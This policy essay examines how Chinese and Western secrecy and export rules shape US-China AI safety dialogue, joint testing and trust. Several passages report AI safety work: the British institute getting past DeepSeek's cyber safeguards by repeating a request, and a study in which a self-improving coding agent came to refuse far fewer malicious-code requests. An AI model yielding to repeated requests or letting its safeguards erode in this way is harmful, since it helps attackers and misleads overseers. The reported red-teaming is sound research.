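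The association can bring people together. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a meeting that CnAISDA held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than seventy people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's work on automated evaluation of frontier models, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are. Yao argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations.

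The organisers reported no agreement to run a joint test. Chinese secrecy law is no less strict in a closed meeting, especially when foreign officials attend, so the speakers presumably kept to material they could have presented in public.

### Outside the international network

Government AI safety institutes have their own network. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members as of December 2025: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. That month, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

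China is not a member of the network. The simplest reason for its original absence is that the network started in November 2024, three months before CnAISDA existed. China has probably stayed out for political reasons. Singer and colleagues found little American interest in engaging with CnAISDA, and Washington has put BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on the Entity List.

Joining the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would not by itself force China to reveal secrets. In their mission statement, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED) as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members plan to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", so each can hold back whatever its own law protects. The members' first tests also covered fairly non-sensitive subjects. Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, according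 to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). One of the languages was Cantonese, so testers checked models in a Chinese language without a Chinese institute among the members.

Joint testing of unreleased models is harder, but possible between close allies. In December 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. A Chinese equivalent would require a company like Alibaba to show an unreleased model to a foreign government. Even if the company agreed, the risks over intelligence and technology exports would remain.

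Singapore has come closest to joint testing with China. Singer and colleagues report that it worked with BAAI on red-teaming. In that exercise, in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries tried to make four language models produce cultural stereotypes. The subject was unrelated to weapons, and the Chinese participants had no Chinese model to protect, because the models came from Anthropic, Meta, the Canadian company Cohere and a Singaporean programme.

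Singapore has since widened the exercise. The page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a 2026 challenge in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for data leaks in AI applications, and a joint test with South Korea of whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data. It is unclear whether China took part in the challenge. How agents handle confidential data would be a suitable subject for joint research, since testers can invent the data.

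The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues, but it has tested Chinese models by itself, and no joint test is known. It once got past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by repeating its request, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. DeepSeek's staff could probably have told the British institute why this worked and whether the company's own service had the same fault.

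### What rivals can study together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which kinds of safety research carry the least risk for countries that distrust each other. They name four risks of cooperation:

- It may advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.
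- It may help the rival more than oneself.
- It may expose other sensitive information. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do, for example, researchers may need to know the weak points of the power grid.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research, and judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They reason that verification usually means checking a claim one side has already made. For example, a method for confirming how much compute a training run used does not make anyone's model stronger. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what everyone already knows.

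There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology despite secrecy. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The authors all have Western affiliations, and their examples of how governments manage the risks of cooperation include American export lists and investment screening but not Chinese secrecy law. The table's third column summarises their analysis, and the fourth adds the Chinese rules that seem most likely to apply.

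| Area | Example | What might leak | Chinese rules most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming the compute used in a training run | Details of chips and of a data centre's security | Trade secrets; state secrets at government sites; combined data |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident | Little, unless the text covers security practices in detail | Work secrets, if a regulator's unpublished draft is involved |
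| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a joint research cluster | Details of existing national systems | Technology export rules |
| Evaluations | Tests of cyber or biological abilities | Techniques for drawing out hidden abilities; knowledge of weapons or weak points | Intelligence; important data; rules on software vulnerabilities |

Protocols look like the safest area for joint research, both technically and legally. Verification looks less safe in China than Bucknall and colleagues suggest, at least after the early theoretical stage. They acknowledge that hardware methods could require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security systems. The maker and origin of their chips are among the facts Chinese companies are least willing to reveal. Researchers could design a verification method on paper without difficulty, then find that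 nobody in China would let them test it on a real cluster.

The paper's risk ratings are also averages over broad areas. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing a general testing framework, such as the software the British institute publishes, or in jointly testing whether models give false or biased answers. A Chinese university could probably do both. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest building a verification method openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide a back door in it. Open development would also suit Chinese participants, because nobody could accuse them of leaking a design that is already public.

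### Joint papers that exist

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and remained so through the end of the data. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The data end before 2023, so they cannot show whether the Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 or the revised State Secrets Law of 2024 reduced joint work.

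In April 2025, researchers from institutions including Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI R&D* with Western colleagues. The paper, about AI systems that improve other AI systems, recommends that developers who discover a potentially catastrophic risk quickly tell their home governments. This recommendation fits Chinese law because a developer can follow it without disclosing anything to foreigners.

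*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) has Chinese and Western authors, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. It discusses how to turn an agreement's goals into checkable claims, and compares verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It describes possible mechanisms but does not test them on any country's data centres. It says workable arrangements will require testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

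Experimental projects are a better guide to what researchers can share across the border. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao, Ren and colleagues from Shanghai AI Laboratory, several other Chinese institutions and Princeton University, examines whether agents that improve with experience become less safe as they do so, even when nobody is attacking them. Such an agent might save notes on past jobs, write its own tools or retrain its model.

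In one experiment, the researchers used an agent built on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. The agent accumulated records of earlier coding work and consulted them in new tasks. Before accumulating these records, it refused nearly all the requests for malicious code in a public test called RedCode-Gen, but afterwards it refused only a little over half. The team also found that agents, including some built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes created or reused software tools with security flaws.

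The experiment needed very little confidential material. The coding tasks and malicious requests came from public benchmarks that researchers at American universities had helped build. Alibaba had published Qwen3-Coder's weights, so the team could run the model on any large enough set of chips, in Shanghai or in New Jersey. Gemini runs on Google's servers, so the team sent the prompts for that part to an American company and received the answers. The co-authors must also have exchanged drafts and results, and the team then put its code and data online.

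A joint project can publish a worrying result about a Chinese model, but in this case the model was already public and the result concerned a general weakness in agents, not a particular developer's plans.

### Where a project gets stuck

Suppose the same group wanted to test whether an unreleased Chinese model, working as an agent, becomes more likely to help with biological weapons as it gains experience. Each stage of the work would raise a different problem.

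Secrecy would make it difficult even to choose a research question. If the Chinese institution later had to protect a result while it sought a ruling, its foreign partners might already have seen it. A careful institution would want to settle this before the project started, most easily by declining the topic. Secrecy probably does the most damage and leaves the least evidence at this stage, because a count of cancelled papers doesn't include projects that nobody proposed. Funding can have the same effect, since a grant from a classified programme usually rules out foreign partners.

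The next problem is sharing the materials. The developer would have to release unpublished weights to the group and might need an export licence, especially if the Commerce Ministry's October 2026 proposal took effect. The biological test questions could be sensitive for both sides, and the logs could count as important data. Even in an ordinary project, a laboratory might share its benchmark but not its logs.

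The group might avoid some of this if the foreign partners sent their test software to the developer instead of receiving the model. The developer's staff would run the software in China and return a score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure environments that hide test questions from the developer. But sending the score abroad would carry the same legal risk as sending any other unpublished red-team result. A plain pass or fail would reveal less, though a fail might be the most sensitive result. The foreign partners would also have to trust that the staff had tested the right model.

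Before publication, the Chinese university's secrecy review could remove part of the paper or delay it past a conference deadline. Foreign co-authors usually face no similar review unless they work for a company or a government, and they may already have the full results. If they published the missing part themselves, they might break no law in their own country but put their Chinese colleagues at serious risk. If they accepted the cuts, they might have to put their names on a paper with a row missing from its tables without knowing why, since the reason could itself be secret.

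## Is secrecy law the main reason for guarded talk, and what does it do to trust?

When a Chinese scientist declines to answer a question, her foreign colleagues rarely learn why. She may be following the law, her employer's rules or her government's instructions, or she may not know the answer. Based on the published evidence, secrecy law is probably the main reason for silence about military systems, but not about most other subjects. The law may harm trust more than candour, because a listener who knows that it forbids an answer learns almost nothing from a refusal.

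### What participants say about candour

Few people who attend these meetings describe them in public, and those who do hardly mention secrecy law. The most detailed account is Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from May 2026. Its author has taken part in Track II exchanges, apparently on the Chinese side, and enjoyed the debates and found the Americans serious and well informed. But the two sides, the author noticed, meant different things by "AI safety". The Chinese mostly meant chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic misuse and agents that escape control. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation.

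The essay also lists what Chinese observers see as obstacles to official cooperation. They doubt that American safety proposals are sincere while Washington tightens chip controls, and they worry that a later Congress or president would abandon any deal. They also fear that joint evaluations or red-teaming could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, so they would probably refuse any inspection of a model's weights, code and training data. This last fear is the closest to secrecy, but Chinese companies would have it even without a secrecy law.

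American participants give similar answers. When Ryan Hass of Brookings asked R. David Edelman what had slowed their dialogue with Tsinghua, Edelman named the political relationship between the two governments. Americans also keep quiet to protect the talks. Before a Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and an unnamed former official asked DefenseScoop (2024) to delay its article until the meeting ended, to "protect the process".

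Nobody complains about secrecy law, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Chinese participants take a risk if they say publicly that the law constrains them, and they cannot give examples without disclosing what they withheld. Their American counterparts may not recognise a legal restriction when they encounter one.

Anonymous surveys would be better evidence, but no published survey appears to have asked participants in AI safety dialogues about self-censorship. One of the closest is a 2018 survey by the political scientists Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex of more than 500 China scholars, mostly based at Western universities. About 9% said that Chinese authorities had invited them "to tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, in the previous ten years. About 70% thought self-censorship was a concern in their field. These respondents were foreigners who study China, and a Chinese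 computer scientist has much more to lose by speaking openly.

A questionnaire that asks Chinese delegates whether they feel free to speak might not get honest answers. In a 2019 paper, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used a list experiment to measure Chinese internet users' support for their government. Half the respondents saw a list of harmless statements, and the other half saw the same list with one sensitive statement added. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to admit to a particular opinion. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of how many people agree with the sensitive statement. Support for the government came out about 25 percentage points lower than when the researchers asked directly. The study was about politics, not science, but it is a good reason to distrust such a questionnaire.

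Fear of the law can also change what scientists do even when few of them face charges. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, after a series of American prosecutions over links with China. About 42% said they were afraid to conduct research. They feared the American government, so the survey shows only that such fear can spread widely, not how much of it Chinese law causes.

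### Geneva, May 2024

The official talks of 14 May 2024 are the best case for comparing explanations, because several people have described why they disappointed. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel (The Japan Times, 2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department (White House, 2024). The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission and officials from four technology and economic agencies.

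The two governments summarized the meeting rather differently. The Chinese summary, carried in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), gives as much space to global governance and economic development as to risk. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports both the American complaint about misuse and the Chinese complaint about "restrictions and pressure". China-US Focus reports that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfer.

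Center blames Chinese strategy. In a radio interview transcribed in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says that the Chinese were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and did not take AI risk seriously. Four attendees gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That suspicion remained before the 2026 talks, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety dialogue could be another attempt to contain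 Chinese technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

Other writers blame the choice of delegates. Scott Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He concludes that the two sides expected different conversations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also describe a mismatch. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks on both sides, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking".

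The official readouts don't settle this disagreement. The two American leaders were policy officials, but the American readout does not name the other members of either delegation, who may have included engineers. Three of the Chinese agencies supervise technical work, but they may not have sent technical staff. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military AI, which neither government's summary mentions. They may be partly right, because The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. If so, the Chinese delegates dismissed one extreme risk but took another seriously, which would fit the agreement on nuclear decisions that the presidents reached six months later.

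None of these accounts mentions secrecy law. They are all American or rely heavily on American sources, and Center has a reason to blame the other side for a meeting he helped lead. A Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently. But the law did not stop the Chinese side from discussing runaway AI. Two months earlier, Chinese scientists had signed a public statement in Beijing that named self-copying and power-seeking AI as red lines, and an official could have repeated every word of it. The delegates changed the subject because of their government's priorities, and perhaps because few of them knew the field.

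Secrecy law may have had a smaller effect. A Chinese delegation's instructions are very likely to be state secrets or work secrets, so an official who wanted to explain why he kept returning to export controls could not have shown his counterparts what he had been told to say.

### Telling the explanations apart

The possible reasons for silence should produce different behaviour, so a foreign participant can sometimes tell which is at work.

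| Reason for silence | What a listener would notice | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy law | Speakers discuss published facts freely and stop at unpublished ones | Military systems; unpublished results related to weapons |
| Commercial secrecy | Speakers become more open once a model is on sale | Unreleased models; legally bought chips |
| Instructions to stay on message | Officials repeat set phrases and avoid subjects that others discuss in public | Geneva |
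| Fear of American sanctions | Speakers discuss models but not the type or origin of chips | Restricted and rented chips |
| No technical staff | Delegates cannot answer questions about published research | Geneva, though accounts differ |
| Weak coordination between ministries | Delegates answer only for their own ministry | Official talks |
| Little testing | Speakers have no results to share, even in confidence | Deception and loss of control |

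Weak coordination has received less attention than the other explanations for guarded talk. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, writes that China's leaders apparently asked the state planning commission to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. They never announced this, and he could not confirm how the coordination works. The internet regulator is the natural counterpart on model testing, but he thinks it has little experience of discussing technical matters with foreign officials. In general, he finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and that powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to do so. He warns that parts of his account are informed speculation.

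The Asia Society briefing finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in both governments. Secrecy law probably makes it worse in China, because the official who leads a delegation cannot release another ministry's work secrets. In such cases it's hard to say whether the law or the bureaucracy is keeping the delegate quiet.

The shortage of tests was probably a big factor in 2024 and matters less now. Shanghai AI Laboratory did not publish its first report on frontier risks until July 2025, more than a year after Geneva, so the Chinese delegation may have had few findings to share or withhold. Singer notes that the laboratory has since developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Center also told his interviewer that more Chinese researchers now take these risks seriously and that China's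 leaders talk about them a little more openly.

Timing is another reason to doubt that secrecy law is the main constraint. The revised State Secrets Law took effect two weeks before the Geneva meeting, and more detailed rules followed over the next year or so. Over the same period, Chinese laboratories began to publish tests of dangerous abilities, and Z.ai released cyber scores it would previously have withheld. Publication might have grown even faster under the old rules, and it may have grown while private conversation shrank, especially once the travel curbs of 2026 began. But if the law were the main reason for silence, stricter rules would probably have caused at least a temporary drop in publication, and the published record does not show one.

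Commercial secrecy and fear of sanctions probably explain most of the silence among company staff, while instructions and the choice of delegates probably explain most of it among officials. The law could still matter if those reasons disappeared. If a company decided that telling foreign scientists about an alarming test result would not harm its business, its lawyers would have to ask whether the result was intelligence, which had not mattered while the company wanted to stay silent. Removing the most common reason for silence might therefore produce less openness than foreigners expect.

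### What a refusal tells the listener

In economics, the standard result on voluntary disclosure is that people take silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, those with the best goods will do so. Buyers then think less of the sellers who say nothing, so the next best speak up too, until only the worst stay silent. This works only if everyone is free to speak and buyers know that the sellers have something to report. Under secrecy law, not everyone is free to speak, and because tests are scarce, outsiders can't be sure that a silent party has anything to report.

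A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a foreign scientist thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory has found a dangerous ability in its model. She asks about it and gets no answer. Let $s_1$ be the share of laboratories with such a finding that would stay silent, and $s_0$ the share of laboratories without one that would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her new estimate:

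$$P(\text{finding} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.3\,s_1}{0.3\,s_1 + 0.7\,s_0}$$

If laboratories are free to choose, most of those with bad news will keep quiet and most of those with good news will say so. Take 90% and 20% as the shares that stay silent:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 66\%$$

Her estimate has more than doubled, so the refusal is a warning. Now suppose that the law forbids nearly all disclosure, so that 99% of laboratories with a finding stay silent and so do 95% of those without one:

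$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.99}{0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.7 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.297}{0.962} \approx 31\%$$

She is almost exactly where she started. The refusal neither warns nor reassures her, because a safe laboratory would have given the same one.

The table adds two cases that may be closer to reality. In one, secrecy reviewers let good news through and block bad news. In the other, the listener thinks there is an even chance that the law forbids the laboratory to speak.

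| Why laboratories stay silent | Silent, with a finding | Silent, without one | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choice | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| The law forbids nearly all disclosure | 99% | 95% | 31% |
| Reviewers block only bad news | 99% | 20% | 68% |
| The listener cannot tell choice from law | 94.5% | 57.5% | 41% |

Nobody has measured these rates, and I chose them only to show the direction of the effect. The important figure is the ratio between the two shares. When laboratories choose freely, one with a finding is 4.5 times as likely to stay silent as one without. Under a near-total ban, it is only about 1.04 times as likely.

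Selective review is plausible because the rules on scientific secrets treat damage to the country's reputation as a reason for secrecy. A reviewer who follows them might approve a reassuring result and hold back an embarrassing one. Foreigners who suspected this would be right to find silence alarming, and the law would make Chinese laboratories look no better than if they had chosen to hide their findings.

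A strict ban does the most harm to laboratories that have no dangerous finding to hide. When they can choose, 80% of them say so and get credit for it. Under the ban, only 5% can say so, and foreigners cannot tell the rest from laboratories with a dangerous model.

Silence is a likely source of misunderstanding. An American official who assumes that Chinese laboratories speak when they want to will put the risk at 66% after a refusal. A Chinese engineer who knows that the law forbids an answer thinks the refusal should not have changed the estimate, and may take the American's suspicion for hostility. According to Business Standard, Bessent said in November that the new official dialogue was meant in part to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

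The engineer could say that the law prevents her from answering. If the American believes her, his estimate should fall back towards 31%. But a laboratory with a dangerous finding has at least as much reason to blame the law as one without, so the explanation helps only if he can check that the rules cover the subject. He can often do this for military systems, but rarely for "intelligence", because there is no published list of what it includes.

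A lack of testing makes silence less informative, much as a ban on disclosure does. Suppose now that there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, whether or not anyone has tested for it. If only 40% of laboratories have run the necessary tests and disclose as freely as in the first case, and the rest have no results to disclose, silence raises the estimate only to 38%. In a field where few people test for deception or loss of control, repealing every secrecy rule in China would make silence only slightly more informative.

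A developer's actions can be informative even when its staff say nothing. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights showed outsiders that the company took the model's hacking abilities seriously. Decisions about what to disclose matter most for unreleased models that developers keep on their own servers.

### Can trust grow without secrets?

People who run these dialogues can reply that trust does not depend on sharing confidential information. Colleagues who meet repeatedly can learn who reports results accurately, who admits mistakes and who keeps conversations private, even if they discuss only published work.

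Checking a colleague's claims can build trust even when secrecy law limits what she can say. Suppose a foreign scientist thinks a new Chinese colleague is equally likely to report carefully or to shade the truth. Claims hold up 95% of the time if they come from a careful reporter, and 70% of the time if they come from someone who shades the truth. If the foreigner checks five of her claims against published sources and all five hold up, the chance that she is careful rises from 50% to 82%. He then has good reason to believe her when she says she is not allowed to answer a question, though he still doesn't know the answer.

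The evidence from dialogues is encouraging but comes from people who have invested years in them. According to Geopolitechs, deeper conversations gave both sides a clearer sense of each other's real concerns and practical constraints. Hass says that progress in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has been "very jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by one that achieves a lot. His account suggests that a few guarded meetings are a poor reason to give up. But such uneven progress also makes failure hard to recognise, since participants in an unproductive dialogue can always say that the next step is coming. Nobody has published a measure of participants' trust before and after these dialogues.

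Participants disagree about what the dialogue can build. Edelman counts on mutual interest more than trust, while his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, hopes for something between the two. In a September 2026 article for *Foreign Policy*, which CISS also posted, she wrote that dialogue cannot remove strategic competition but can manage shared risks and build technical confidence. That aim is reasonable because one side can have confidence in the other's test methods without trusting its government.

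The other reply draws on the Cold War. Edelman mentions that Washington and Moscow managed at times to discuss their most important security interests. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, recalls that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in 1985, at a dangerous moment. They settled few disputes but showed that dialogue could begin before trust existed. The scientists of the period are a closer comparison, because leaders can decide what to reveal.

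In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They included Americans, Soviets and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend meetings abroad, and American law threatened anyone who disclosed nuclear weapons data with long prison terms. The meetings continued anyway. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors that could help monitor underground nuclear tests without foreign staff on site. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three on Soviet territory.

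*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, draws on Soviet archives and interviews to argue that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. This is the best evidence that scientists bound by strict secrecy can achieve something together. It cannot rule out that the governments would have reached the same policies without these contacts, and participants have reason to remember the meetings as important.

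Secrecy also worsened a Cold War dispute over detecting nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect most nuclear tests. American underground explosions that autumn then showed that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the Americans presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side saw an attempt to reopen a settled question. Only the Americans had the measurements, so Soviet scientists had to accept a rival's word for facts that suited the rival's position. A Chinese laboratory could easily react the same way to unpublished American AI test results, as could an American laboratory to Chinese ones.

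Khrushchev's offer did not lead to a ban on underground tests either, because the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. Contact between scientists helped work out what was detectable, but the treaty relied more on detection than on trust.

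Open-weight models are the nearest AI equivalent, since a foreign tester can examine one whatever its developer says. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model on their own, so if a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco finds a dangerous ability in one, they will learn of it only if somebody with permission decides to tell them.

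## What are Western participants forbidden or unwilling to disclose?

An engineer at an American laboratory who finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model can have difficulty getting permission to discuss it with a Chinese colleague. The engineer has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, and describing the finding could in some cases count as an export. A university professor has much more freedom, because American export law does not restrict published science or most university research.

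### When a conversation is an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. A person can release technology by talking about it. Releasing it to someone abroad is an ordinary export, while releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An American who explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese visitor in Boston needs the same licence as one who posts the instructions to Shanghai. Refugees and people with American permanent residence do not count as foreign, so one Chinese member of a team may be allowed to hear a talk that another is not.

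Very little of what AI safety researchers discuss is on the list of controlled technologies. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the closest item, the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The Trump administration never enforced that control, and Holland & Knight reports that the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed it.

The exemptions for published information and fundamental research matter more in practice. Information counts as published if anyone can get it without restriction, for instance in a journal, on a website or at an open conference. Fundamental research is scientific work whose results are ordinarily published, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. Results that a researcher intends to publish are exempt even before they appear, so the Berkeley professor can tell a visitor from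 Tsinghua about next month's paper, but she cannot pass on controlled material that a company lent her for the work.

An American can often resolve an export-control problem by publishing the information first. Unless the information is classified or belongs to somebody else, she needs no licence to post it online, and afterwards she may discuss it with anyone. A closed meeting does not give her this protection. If the organisers invite thirty people and ask them not to attribute what they hear, people are more candid, but the discussion is not open to the public. A company researcher who describes an unpublished technique there therefore cannot use publication as a legal defence.

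Anyone unsure can ask the bureau to classify a technology or give an advisory opinion. Wilful violations can bring up to twenty years in prison. The best-known case against an academic arose under the separate rules on weapons. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see controlled data from an Air Force drone project, and carried project documents on a trip to China.

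### Working with organisations on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A listed organisation needs a licence to get anything subject to the export rules, and officials start from a presumption of refusal, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. Several listed organisations matter to AI safety work:

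| Organisation | Listed | Why it matters to a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | January 2025 | Signed the Seoul commitments; publishes safety results |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | March 2025 | Founding member of China's AI safety institute |
| SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek | October 2019 | Established AI companies |
| Huawei | May 2019 | Makes AI chips and models |
| The seven defence universities | Various dates, up to 2020 | Employ many AI researchers |
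| Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | November 2026 | Part of a leading model developer |

An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Tsinghua and Moonshot do not appear to be on the list either. The Apex decision shows how little notice a partner may get. The bureau cited a significant risk that Apex and six other firms would divert chips, but gave no specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba calls the listing an error.

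An American researcher who wants to work with Z.ai's safety team may download GLM-5.3, test it and send the company her published findings. She may also sit on a panel with its staff, and write a paper with them if all her contributions come from published or fundamental research. She needs a licence to send them her employer's unpublished testing software, because Z.ai is a listed organisation, and for most of these the requirement covers everything subject to US export rules. She could probably send the same software to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, because most AI software is too ordinary to need one.

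Since 2022, an exception for technical standards has let Americans share low-sensitivity technology with listed organisations while developing a standard intended for publication. Work on a common scale for AI incidents might qualify if it took place in a standards body. A separate rule forbids Americans to support Chinese military-intelligence users, even if no American product is transferred.

Files containing personal data raise other problems. A Justice Department programme that began in April 2025 restricts deals that would give Chinese organisations bulk data about Americans, even if the data are anonymous. The thresholds range from more than 100 people for genetic data to more than 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to account details. The programme mainly covers commercial arrangements, so a free exchange between two research groups may fall outside it. European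 law restricts non-commercial transfers too. The European Union has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, and in May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely for sending European users' data to China. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by sharing logs of conversations with invented users.

### Mythos and the order of 12 June

The American government showed in 2026 that it could also restrict access to a model itself. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the programme included 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese.

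That month a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff to let China use Mythos, and they refused. According to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, she made the request outside the formal sessions of a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore. National Security Council officials were alarmed when they heard, and American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved the request. The Chinese embassy's spokesman said he was not familiar with the exchange.

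Chinese officials plausibly argued that China needed access to such models to find flaws in its own critical infrastructure. But attackers can use the same models to find flaws too. Former American officials told the newspaper that Washington hoped its intelligence agencies could use the new system to get into sensitive Chinese networks while China remained behind. A Chinese participant who knew this would find it hard to see the refusal as a safety measure. MacCarthy and Schonander think American models should stay off the agenda of the official talks because any offer of access is now politically impossible in Washington.

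Under Carnegie's meeting rules, participants had agreed not to attribute information discussed in the sessions, but within weeks the White House knew about the request and newspapers had reported it. Whoever passed it on may not have broken the rule, because the conversation took place outside the sessions. Chinese participants may reasonably be more careful in informal conversations in the future.

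On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with strong safeguards, and gave trusted partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

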